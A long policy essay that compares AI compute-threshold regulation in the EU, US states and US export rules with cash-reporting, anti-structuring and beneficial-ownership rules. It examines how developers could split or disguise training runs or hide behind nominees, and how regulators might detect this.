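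The Commission can ask for such details itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Keeping a model in-house may not exempt the developer (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). But Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gives the Commission the right to obtain usage data from cloud providers. So the EU has developers' own reports and the power to ask follow-up questions, but no routine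 reports from third parties.

Two American states use compute only to decide whom their laws cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but they don't have to send a FLOP count.

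New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, with the same 10²⁶ threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. In both states, developers determine whether they have crossed the threshold, and no provider reports on it.

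The US federal government came closer to a regular reporting system. Under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making these reports quarterly, covering activity under way or planned for the next six months. The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

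Reports on clusters would have complemented the reports on runs. A cluster at the threshold, running at 35 percent of peak, performs about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If its owner had reported no run above 10²⁶, officials could have asked what the chips were doing. The proposal had not taken effect when President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on, and it never did.

### Compute outside the count

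The EU definition of training compute is the most detailed so far. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count any compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, with some exceptions.

| Compute spent on | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Yes |
| Generating private artificial training data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
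| Generating artificial data that is open to the public | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that grades answers | No |
| Training another model whose outputs this one learns from | No |
| Answering users' questions after release | No |

Most of the exceptions are sensible, since a failed experiment adds nothing to the finished model. But they give the developer the same freedom that an unreported cost line gives a firm. Suppose a cloud provider had reported the 43.2 million chip-hours of the 20,000-chip example. The developer could not dispute that total, but it could say that 85 percent went to experiments and to serving users. The remaining training would then come to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. The claim could be true, because AI companies do use a great deal of compute for both. As in Ecuador, the regulator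 would need something like an audit to check. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose is meant to close this gap.

Even an accurate count of FLOP has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. The main training run, called pre-training, teaches a model to predict text, and Erben and colleagues describe a strong relationship between its compute and how well the model predicts. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This can greatly improve particular skills with comparatively little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on this later stage.

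Later training can also move a model across the threshold after its developer has decided that no notification is due. If pre-training takes 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later training makes up 20 percent of the total, the total is 10.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the threshold. To account for this, the guidelines treat all versions that a developer makes from one pre-training run as a single model and add the compute from later training to its total.

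The count of training compute leaves out compute used at inference. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have built models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning often improves the answers. A model that writes 100,000 words of reasoning uses roughly a hundred times as much compute per answer as one that writes 1,000, but both could have used the same amount of compute in training. Anyone with enough chips can therefore get better results from a model without doing any training that would be reported to a regulator. A rule about training could address this only indirectly, for example by requiring the developer to test the model at the highest reasoning effort that users could afford.

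The count also becomes less informative as algorithms improve, because each FLOP then yields more capability. Erben and colleagues had a separate concern, that 10²⁵ would soon cover too many models for regulators to examine properly, and suggested raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the 10²⁵ threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

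### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also get capability from someone else's training run. In distillation, it trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, such as the answers to millions of questions. In September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

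A compute threshold captures little of this, as a rough example shows. Suppose the stronger model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A competitor pre-trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then collects a trillion tokens of answers from the stronger model. If that model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, producing the answers takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and training on them takes about the same amount. The total is 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Under the guidelines, the competitor does not count the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the stronger model, although that training made the answers useful. It should count the compute that produced the answers, but it would have to guess the amount because it doesn't know how large the other company's model is.

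New York's legislature addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million.

A training threshold could still help a regulator detect a new level of capability despite distillation. A model that learns only by imitation will usually be weaker than the one it imitates, so somebody has to train the stronger model first, and that run is as large and visible as ever. But the threshold would not show how many companies have something close to that capability a few months later.

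In distillation, the company that runs the stronger model can also serve as an outside observer. It sees the queries and has a reason to report them, because it doesn't want to train its competitors. The Chilean bakery is in a similar position, since its interest in getting a receipt exposes the mill's sale. A record of unusually heavy querying would give a regulator evidence of distillation that a chip count can't provide, at least if the company knows who is behind the accounts.

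Regulators could also start from the finished model. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, much as tax inspectors compare a taxpayer's house and cars with her declared income. A mismatch would not prove a false report, since the developer might have found a better training method or distilled another model, but the regulator would want to know about either. The EU can already act on capability alone, because the Commission may designate a model as one of the most capable even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

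### Telling training from inference

The largest gap in a provider's record of chip-hours is that it doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or running one. Chips measure their own activity, and a provider can collect these readings, known as telemetry, without seeing the customer's code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests how much a provider can learn from these readings. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on AI development, and Tajdari works at the University of Virginia.

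One study sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. It recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Some runs trained models, some ran finished models, and others did unrelated work such as scientific simulation or video processing. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, then had to identify the training runs. Training has a physical signature because the backward step that corrects the model takes about twice as much computation as the forward step that makes a prediction, so it uses more energy.

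The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, and five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty. It recognised 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of everything else. In a large cloud where 50 of every 1,000 jobs are training, it would flag about 49 of them and 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. A provider could address this by checking only customers who use thousands of chips for weeks. But watching a job for longer will not fix every error, because a classifier that misclassifies an unusual kind of work will probably keep doing so.

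Accuracy also depends on how familiar the chips and workloads are to the classifier. A classifier trained on data from one kind of data-centre chip was more than 90 percent accurate on other data-centre chips. One trained on data from consumer chips often scored below 50 percent on data-centre chips, no better than chance. On the hardest unexpected workloads, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent. A provider would probably have to retrain the classifier whenever new chips or methods appeared. The largest tests used only eight chips, a tiny fraction of the number in a run near a legal threshold.

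Some work, such as reinforcement learning, may not fit either label. Reinforcement learning alternates between running the model to produce attempts and updating it with the results, and much of its computation is therefore inference. The EU rules count computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, even if it looks like inference at the chip level. A regulator would have to decide how to treat such a job before it could judge whether the classifier had labelled it correctly.

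If the classifier works on a customer's job, the provider can tell how many of the billed hours were training and estimate the share of peak speed the chips achieved. It could then fill in all four numbers in the FLOP formula without relying on the customer. This is most useful when the provider is independent. A developer that owns its data centre controls the software that reads the chips, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would stop it from switching off or altering the readings.

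Telemetry can show that a group of chips was training on a certain day, but even perfect telemetry would not show which model it was training. The thresholds apply to the total compute behind a single model, which may have come from several runs, months apart and perhaps on different providers' chips. To add up the right runs, a regulator would still need the developer's own records and some way to check them.

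## Reporting thresholds and splitting below them

Structuring means splitting an activity so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, and any published threshold creates an incentive to do it. A bank customer can try to avoid a report to the government on a $15,000 cash deposit by making two deposits of $7,500, and a developer can divide a large training run in a similar way. Banks have had to add up split cash transactions since the 1970s.

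Authorities publish thresholds despite the risk of splitting because, without them, banks would have to report every corner shop's takings, and officials would have to store and search records that almost never matter. A compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, whose training runs are often thousands of times smaller than the largest ones, from reporting.

### The $10,000 cash report

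Congress passed the law now known as the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970. Two years later the Treasury set the threshold for cash reports at $10,000, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). If a customer deposits or withdraws more than that in cash in a day, the bank must send a report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN received 21.5 million of these reports in fiscal year 2025, or about 59,000 a day, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

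The bank has to add up a customer's cash transactions over one business day, even if they are made at different times, at different branches or in different accounts. If the cook deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 at another branch in the afternoon, the bank reports $11,000. In about 89 percent of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal 2025 and could link to a cash report, a main suspect had at least one report that combined several transactions. But GAO found that banks were sometimes unsure which transactions to combine, and some police agencies said that large reports combining the transactions of unrelated people were no use to them.

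The adding-up rule covers only deposits made at one bank on one day. Deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday produce no cash report, and neither do deposits of $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to evade the report, which is called structuring. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the offence depends on that purpose, so it applies even if the money is legal. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's text of the same section, or ten if the person also breaks another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

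It is hard to prove why someone split a transaction. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler, paid part of a casino debt with cashier's cheques that he had bought with cash at several banks, each for less than $10,000. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the person knew about the reporting requirement and was trying to avoid it. The offence has also caught people who earned their money legally. In 2017 the Treasury's tax inspector general found that such cases made up most of the structuring seizures it sampled. Two years later Congress barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless it came from a crime or was structured to conceal one.

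Banks must also report suspicious transactions, and this duty covers much smaller sums. A teller who sees a customer deposit $9,500 every few days can report the pattern even though no single day crosses the threshold. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025.

A regulator of compute could copy all of this, but it would have to consider why a developer split its purchases. A developer may rent from three providers because none has enough chips free, and an offence that ignored its reasons would punish ordinary purchasing.

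### Clustering just below the line

Economists can detect this kind of avoidance from statistics alone. If a threshold had no effect on behaviour, the number of firms would change smoothly with size, so an excess just below the threshold suggests avoidance. Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found such an excess in *Under the Radar* (2018), a study of Spain, where a special tax unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. The excess was larger in industries whose sales leave more of a paper trail, probably because extra inspectors are a greater threat when they have records to check. Rented compute also leaves detailed records, so developers may have a strong reason to stay below a threshold that triggers inspections.

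Individuals do this too. Americans who deduct more than $500 of donated goods from their taxable income have to attach an extra form, and Alisa Tazhitdinova found in *Reducing Evasion through Self-Reporting* (2018) that claims cluster at the $500 limit. Some of these people may be exaggerating and afraid of questions. Others may have given more and decided the form wasn't worth the trouble, so the cluster shows only that the threshold changes what people declare.

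Chip designers respond to thresholds openly. In October 2023 the United States tightened its controls on chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which covered Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card. Two months later Nvidia released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. This was legal, and the rule arguably worked, since Chinese buyers got a slower chip.

The statistical method won't help much with training runs. A cluster is visible among thousands of Spanish firms, but with a few dozen models near a threshold, three runs just below it could easily be chance. With so few models, a regulator can question each developer individually. A declared total of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would be a good reason to ask for the full calculation.

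### Splitting a training run

The EU threshold applies to all the training compute behind a model, so a developer that splits a run still has to notify the Commission. Splitting only makes a failure to notify harder to detect. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of four providers. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, but each provider sees usage far below it.

Heim and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a level that discourages developers from splitting a run across providers. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold is slightly above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part of a next-generation run below it. This would be less of a deterrent for a run that needs only twice the threshold's compute, since three providers would be enough.

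Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose to find split runs by combining the providers' records. (Fist also worked on the proposal by Heim and colleagues.) Their scheme rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of the most capable models.
2. These providers record the chips and time that each job uses, the traffic between machines, the data going in and out, and the energy consumed.
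3. They know who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which could use codes instead of customers' names.
5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months, because competitors would overtake a model that took much longer.

The fourth assumption is the furthest from reality. Seferis and Fist say that providers have so far shared such information only partially, and that the main obstacle is political because the US, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

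They sort evasion into three classes. A developer can run the parts of a job one after another, run them at the same time under different accounts or providers, or disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation. To detect all three, the providers and the central body would go through these steps:

1. The provider asks the customer what a job is for. If the customer says training, the provider records it as training.
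2. Otherwise the provider compares the job's total computation, its speed and the traffic between its machines with set limits. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two as possible training.
3. For each customer, the central body collects the jobs marked as training or possible training and adds up those that ran one after another.
4. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and then combinations of both.
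5. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the customer is computing fast enough to reach the threshold in a few years, inspectors take a closer look.

The limit on total computation in the second step has to be far below the legal threshold, or the parts of a split run would go unnoticed. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The speed limit in the last step is meant to catch a developer that splits its run across time. Seferis and Fist would set it so that anyone who stays below it needs at least three years to finish. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that is about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 3,000 H100s at 35 percent of their peak speed. They accept that a patient developer could still finish, but they consider a delay of three years or more effectively safe because the best models would have improved by then and governments would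 have had time to react. That is reasonable while the best models keep improving. Under an agreement that halted large training runs, such as the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, the best models would stop improving, and a three-year run could still put the cheater ahead.

Disguise is the easiest class to deal with. A developer can add fake activity to a training job but cannot remove the computation that training needs, so a large job still exceeds the limits. The drawback is false alarms. A service that answers millions of users' questions also does an enormous amount of computation at high speed, and would probably count as possible training all year round. Seferis and Fist prefer too many inspections to a missed run, and think the extra inspections are acceptable because so few companies can afford training on this scale.

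They conclude from reasoning about the scheme that detection is probably feasible and practical. They did not run the scheme on real jobs, and they note that public records of cloud jobs don't resemble the training of the largest models.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this could fail if a developer trains a model in parallel parts that hardly need to communicate, because the fourth step would have nothing with which to connect them. They thought such training unlikely to work for the largest models, since researchers had shown it only for small ones, but they recommended that governments follow the research closely. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, questions whether authorities would detect a large run that a developer had spread over many small sites.

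The assumptions leave two other gaps. Developers with their own data centres aren't customers of any provider, so the scheme covers them only if the law makes them report on themselves. The central body also adds up jobs by customer, so if a developer rents through several companies with no visible connection, it counts each company's jobs separately.

### Twelve million TPP

The US export rule of November 2026 sets its threshold in TPP, so it limits how much computing power a customer can use at any moment. For customers from China and other embargoed countries, the limit is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each.

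If those chips run for 90 days at 30 percent of their peak speed, they perform

758 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about a sixth of the EU threshold. The chips would need almost 17 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, just inside the 18 months that Seferis and Fist consider useful. A better-run cluster, or one that uses 8-bit numbers, could halve that time. So a customer below the threshold can train a mid-sized model or adapt an existing one, but can't quickly train a model from scratch at the scale of the leading companies.

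Unlike a limit on total FLOP, a limit on capacity applies at every moment, so a customer gains nothing by dividing its work into consecutive jobs, but it could still divide the work between places. The rule partly covers this by adding up the TPP of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without that provision, an operator could stay under the limit by putting 700 chips in each of ten neighbouring buildings.

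The provision also gives operators a reason to cut the links between their sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The US government may want this, because sites that don't share resources are less useful for one large training run. But a customer could still rent from several unconnected operators, each below the threshold, and the rule would not add up the customer's use across them.

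| Rule | What it adds up | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US cash reports | One customer's cash at one bank in one business day | Other days and other banks |
| EU training threshold | All counted training compute for one model, over any period and at any provider | Nothing on paper, but no outsider sees the total |
| US export rule of November 2026 | TPP provided to covered customers at one data centre or a linked group | Unlinked sites, and how long the customer uses the chips |

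TPP also doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which matters a great deal when a model answers users' questions. Nvidia's H200 reads its memory about 40 percent faster than the H100, but the November threshold counts the two chips as equal because their TPP is practically the same. In a separate January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, BIS set limits on both TPP and memory read speed.

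### How thresholds age

A fixed cash threshold catches more transactions as prices rise. $10,000 in 1972 had the buying power of about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO estimates that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

Several members of Congress want to raise the reporting threshold. In October 2025 the Senate Banking Committee's *STREAMLINE Act* proposed raising it to $30,000, with later adjustments for inflation. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) called the current threshold outdated in a letter to FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki. She told lawmakers in July that the Treasury might act, although its pending proposal left the threshold unchanged (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Lowering thresholds has also been difficult, and in November FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old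 plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

One argument against raising the cash threshold is that many of the reports IRS criminal investigators use are for amounts just above it. The median amount on the cash reports they used was between $12,000 and $12,543, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. A $30,000 threshold would therefore have removed more than half of these reports, along with millions that nobody opened.

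Unlike a fixed cash threshold, which inflation makes stricter, a fixed compute threshold becomes looser over time because better algorithms let increasingly capable models fall below it. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed FLOP threshold loosens by as large a factor in 22 months as inflation tightened the cash threshold in 51 years.

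A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, when the US executive order adopted that figure, would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later. That is well below the EU threshold, and the 758 H100s could supply that much in a little over six months. The TPP limit therefore also becomes less effective over time, although it adjusts for better hardware because a faster chip uses more of the allowance.

As budgets grow, however, more models cross a fixed FLOP threshold each year, and the models just below it become more capable. The regulator then has more notifications to read and more reason to worry about the developers that didn't send one.

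Seferis and Fist want experts to review the thresholds regularly, changing the numbers but not the detection steps. A regulator could also adjust a threshold automatically, as the Senate bill would do for cash, but it would need something like a price index. Statisticians can collect prices in shops, whereas to index a FLOP threshold they would need to know how much compute it takes this year to match last year's models, and the companies the threshold covers hold most of that information.

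## Beneficial-ownership registers and the person behind a company

An authority can add up the parts of a split training run only if it knows which customers are under common control. One person may control five companies, and in most countries setting up a company is cheap and quick. Governments have the same problem with money launderers and tax evaders, so many now keep registers of beneficial owners.

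### One customer in five countries

Suppose Alder Models, a company registered in Britain, rents chips from a cloud provider. Alder Holdings, a company in the British Virgin Islands, owns all the shares of Alder Models. The shares of Alder Holdings are in the name of Mr Adams, a lawyer in Cyprus, who has signed a private agreement to hold them for Ms Lin in Shanghai. The managers of Alder Models work in Singapore.

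| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Whoever the company's records list as the shareholder | Alder Holdings owns Alder Models, and Mr Adams owns Alder Holdings |
| Ultimate parent | The company at the top of the chain | Alder Holdings |
| Nominee | Someone who holds shares in his or her own name for another person | Mr Adams |
| Headquarters | The place from which managers run the company | Singapore |
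| Beneficial owner | The natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company | Ms Lin |

A rule could treat this customer as British, Singaporean or Chinese, depending on which of these it looks at.

Owning and controlling a company usually go together, but either can make someone a person with significant control (PSC), the British term for a beneficial owner. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a PSC may hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions in some other way.

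The 25 percent test gives odd results when people hold shares through another company. UK law counts those shares only for a person with a majority stake in that company. If Ms Lin had 49 percent of Alder Holdings and a partner had 51 percent, the partner would count as holding all of Alder Models and Ms Lin none of it, although she would be entitled to almost half the profits.

### What outsiders found in the British register

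Since 2016, UK companies have had to name the people with significant control over them. For years Companies House, the British registrar, published this information without checking it. Anyone could download the data, so outsiders did much of the checking.

Data scientists who spent a weekend with the register found some trivial errors, including more than 500 ways of writing "British" and ten people who had written "Cornish", according to Open Government Partnership's *What Does the UK Beneficial Ownership Data Show Us?* They also found almost 3,000 companies that named a company with a tax-haven address as their owner, which the rules forbid.

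A drop-down menu would fix spelling errors, but false owners are harder to find. In 2019 the campaign group Global Witness counted 336,224 companies that declared no beneficial owner (*UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks*). That is legal if no individual owns more than 25 percent, so the figure mixes honest entries with false ones. Another 6,711 companies had an owner who controlled more than 100 companies, which suggests the owner was a nominee. The most extreme case in Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* is a person listed as the owner of 1,296 entities. Earlier investigations had linked this person to an agent that sells ready-made companies.

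Matching the register against bank records would not necessarily expose Mr Adams. If he tells his bank what he told Companies House, the two records will agree because both come from him. The restaurant's wage report is better evidence because the restaurant knows firsthand what it paid the cook.

### Checking identities

In November 2025 the UK began to require directors and people with significant control (PSCs) to prove who they are. Nobody can now register a company until its directors have verified their identities, and its PSCs then have 14 days to do the same. Existing companies had up to a year to comply.

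By the end of June 2026, only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of PSCs had complied (Geary, *Millions of directors still unverified*, 2026). Companies House had sent 983,000 warning letters by May (Spotlight on Corruption, *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, 2026). Compliance rose as the deadline approached. On 11 November, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, 2026). The remaining 0.5 percent would be about 27,000 of the 5.5 million companies on the register.

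The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). That is about 0.6 percent of the 12 million appointments it verified, so most people on the register had probably given their details correctly. The checks make it much harder to register a company under an invented or stolen name. They do little to stop Mr Adams, who is a real person with a real passport, but they make him easier to trace and give officials a more reliable list of the companies that name him. Acting as a nominee for criminals is now riskier, so he may charge more for it.

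### Foreign companies that own British property

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the UK Parliament created the Register of Overseas Entities, which requires foreign companies that hold British property to name their beneficial owners. A regulated professional, such as a lawyer, must verify the information. A company that doesn't comply may be unable to sell its property.

*Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) examined the register six months after its first deadline. Foreign companies held 152,000 properties in England and Wales, and the public could not find essential information about the beneficial owners of 71 percent of them.

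Some companies had not registered. The researchers could measure this because the land registry keeps its own list of properties that foreign companies own. They compared that list with the new register and found 5,500 owners with no entry. After they excluded owners that were exempt, might have sold their property, or might have been missed by the matching program, at least 3,400 remained, or 12 percent of all foreign companies that owned property. An authority could check the completeness of compute reports in the same way, by comparing them with a list of chips. But the researchers had to match companies by name, and spelling differences hid some true matches, so compute reports should use common identification numbers for customers and data centres.

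Most of the missing information had a legal explanation. At least 27 percent of the registered companies were part of a trust, an arrangement in which one person holds property for another, and the register did not publish who benefited from it. Another 2,300 companies reported no beneficial owner. The professionals did not have to verify that claim, and Advani and colleagues cite a review which concluded that they checked people's identities well but not their status as owners. A company can also truthfully report that it has no registrable owner. If five sanctioned oligarchs each owned 20 percent of a company with a portfolio of London houses, none of them would reach the threshold.

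The government replied that the register was meant to identify who owned the foreign companies, and that information about trusts was for officials only. Even by that narrower aim, the register lacked essential information for 31 percent of the properties. Advani and colleagues recommended lowering the threshold to 5 percent and making random and targeted checks, as the tax authority does.

### Who may look

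In the European Union, the dispute has been about who may see the registers. A 2018 directive required member states to open them to the public. A company and a business owner in Luxembourg challenged this, and on 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement. It held that public access seriously interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection and was not strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands were among the countries that closed their registers to the public within days.

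A directive adopted in 2024 gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", which it presumes journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have. It also keeps access for authorities and for banks checking their customers. Member states had until July 2026 to put these access rules into national law. Some countries restricted access much further. In April 2026 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, criticised Italy for blocking even the police from its database, according to *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026).

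A register of large compute customers would probably be closed too, since AI companies treat their compute use as a trade secret. Outsiders found most of the known errors in the British register, so a closed compute register would need officials to look for errors.

### The American register

The United States had no federal register until Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, over President Trump's veto. From January 2024, tens of millions of companies had to tell the Treasury's FinCEN who owned them. The law restricted access to the database to officials and, with the customer's consent, banks.

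Small-business groups and others challenged the law, and federal judges blocked it nationwide for parts of the winter of 2024–25. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes what followed. Reporting resumed on 18 February 2025. On 2 March the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against American companies and citizens, and an interim rule later that month exempted them. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still report, and they leave out American owners. The exemption covers more than 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026).

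In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as relief for millions of law-abiding owners and said it did not compromise national security. Opponents of the law also objected to compliance costs and the loss of privacy, as American Banker's *Business group asks Treasury to destroy CTA data* reports. Republican attorneys general argued that regulating companies is a job for the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

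GAO says that criminals use American shell companies to launder money from drugs, fraud and cybercrime. Most states collect some names, but these may be managers rather than owners. GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to close the gap, and the Treasury disagreed. In FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*, the head of the national association of district attorneys calls beneficial-ownership reports an "indispensable tool" for prosecutors.

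Millions of honest owners had to file so that investigators could look up a few dishonest ones, which was a real burden, although most small companies have only one or two owners to report. The national security argument is weaker, because the rule exempts every company formed in the United States, whoever owns it. A company that Ms Lin set up in Delaware would have nothing to report.

Nobody knows how useful the database would have been. FinCEN gave six federal law enforcement agencies access in a pilot, but their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and mostly stayed low, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*. FinCEN blamed the drop on lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption.

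FinCEN also plans to delete the information that American companies and citizens have already reported. By November 2024 it had about 6.5 million reports from companies of all kinds. According to *Shall Be Maintained* (Lopez-Kurtz, 2026), the act requires FinCEN to keep each company's information for at least five years after the company ceases to exist, and the agency cited no legal authority for deleting it. FinCEN's stated reasons were privacy, information security and public trust. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. It is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

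A federal appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear challenges to it in October 2026, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). The law remains in force but applies to almost nobody, because Congress let the Treasury grant exemptions. President Trump was able to end the planned reports on large training runs just as easily, because they rested on an executive order. A law requiring compute reports would be harder to undo if it limited the responsible agency's power to exempt companies.

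### A customer behind a nominee

Under a rule based on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, such as the US chip rule of November 2026, a provider would trace Alder Models to Singapore and the British Virgin Islands, and the company could rent chips. A rule based on beneficial owners would require the provider to identify Ms Lin, but the provider would probably get Mr Adams's name and a genuine copy of his passport.

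Nominees should still be harder to use for compute than for property. A flat can stand empty for years, but a training run needs engineers, and some of them will probably learn whom they work for. Renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days costs $43 million, which a lawyer in Cyprus is unlikely to have. A provider that asked where the money came from would have a fair chance of reaching Ms Lin, or of finding that nobody wanted to answer. Companies House cannot examine every filing by hand, but a provider could investigate every customer that spends this much.

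Ms Lin's best response would be to split the run among seven companies, each with its own nominee. Each company would rent about 1,400 chips for $6 million and attract less attention, and the central body that Seferis and Fist propose would not add their jobs together.

Ownership can also change after the check. Foreign companies with British property only have to update their register entries once a year, so a 90-day training run could start and finish between two updates. A provider could require customers to report a change of owner within days, and suspend those that don't.

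### A customer under contract

Birch Labs is a British company that truthfully reports to the register that its founder owns all the shares. But an AI company in an embargoed country lends Birch the money to rent chips, supplies the code, approves the main technical decisions and will receive the only copy of the finished model.

Whether a register would reveal the foreign company depends on the order of the law's tests. Most countries look for people with more than 25 percent of the capital and consider "control via other means" only if they find nobody, according to the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. Under that approach, the register would list only the founder. The British definition treats influence over key decisions as a separate ground, so the people behind the foreign company could count as PSCs too. But someone would have to declare them, and both companies could describe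 their agreement as an ordinary loan and a research contract.

Control by contract can work on a very large scale. Alibaba's parent company, registered in the Cayman Islands and listed in New York, controls some of its Chinese businesses this way because China restricts foreign ownership of internet companies.

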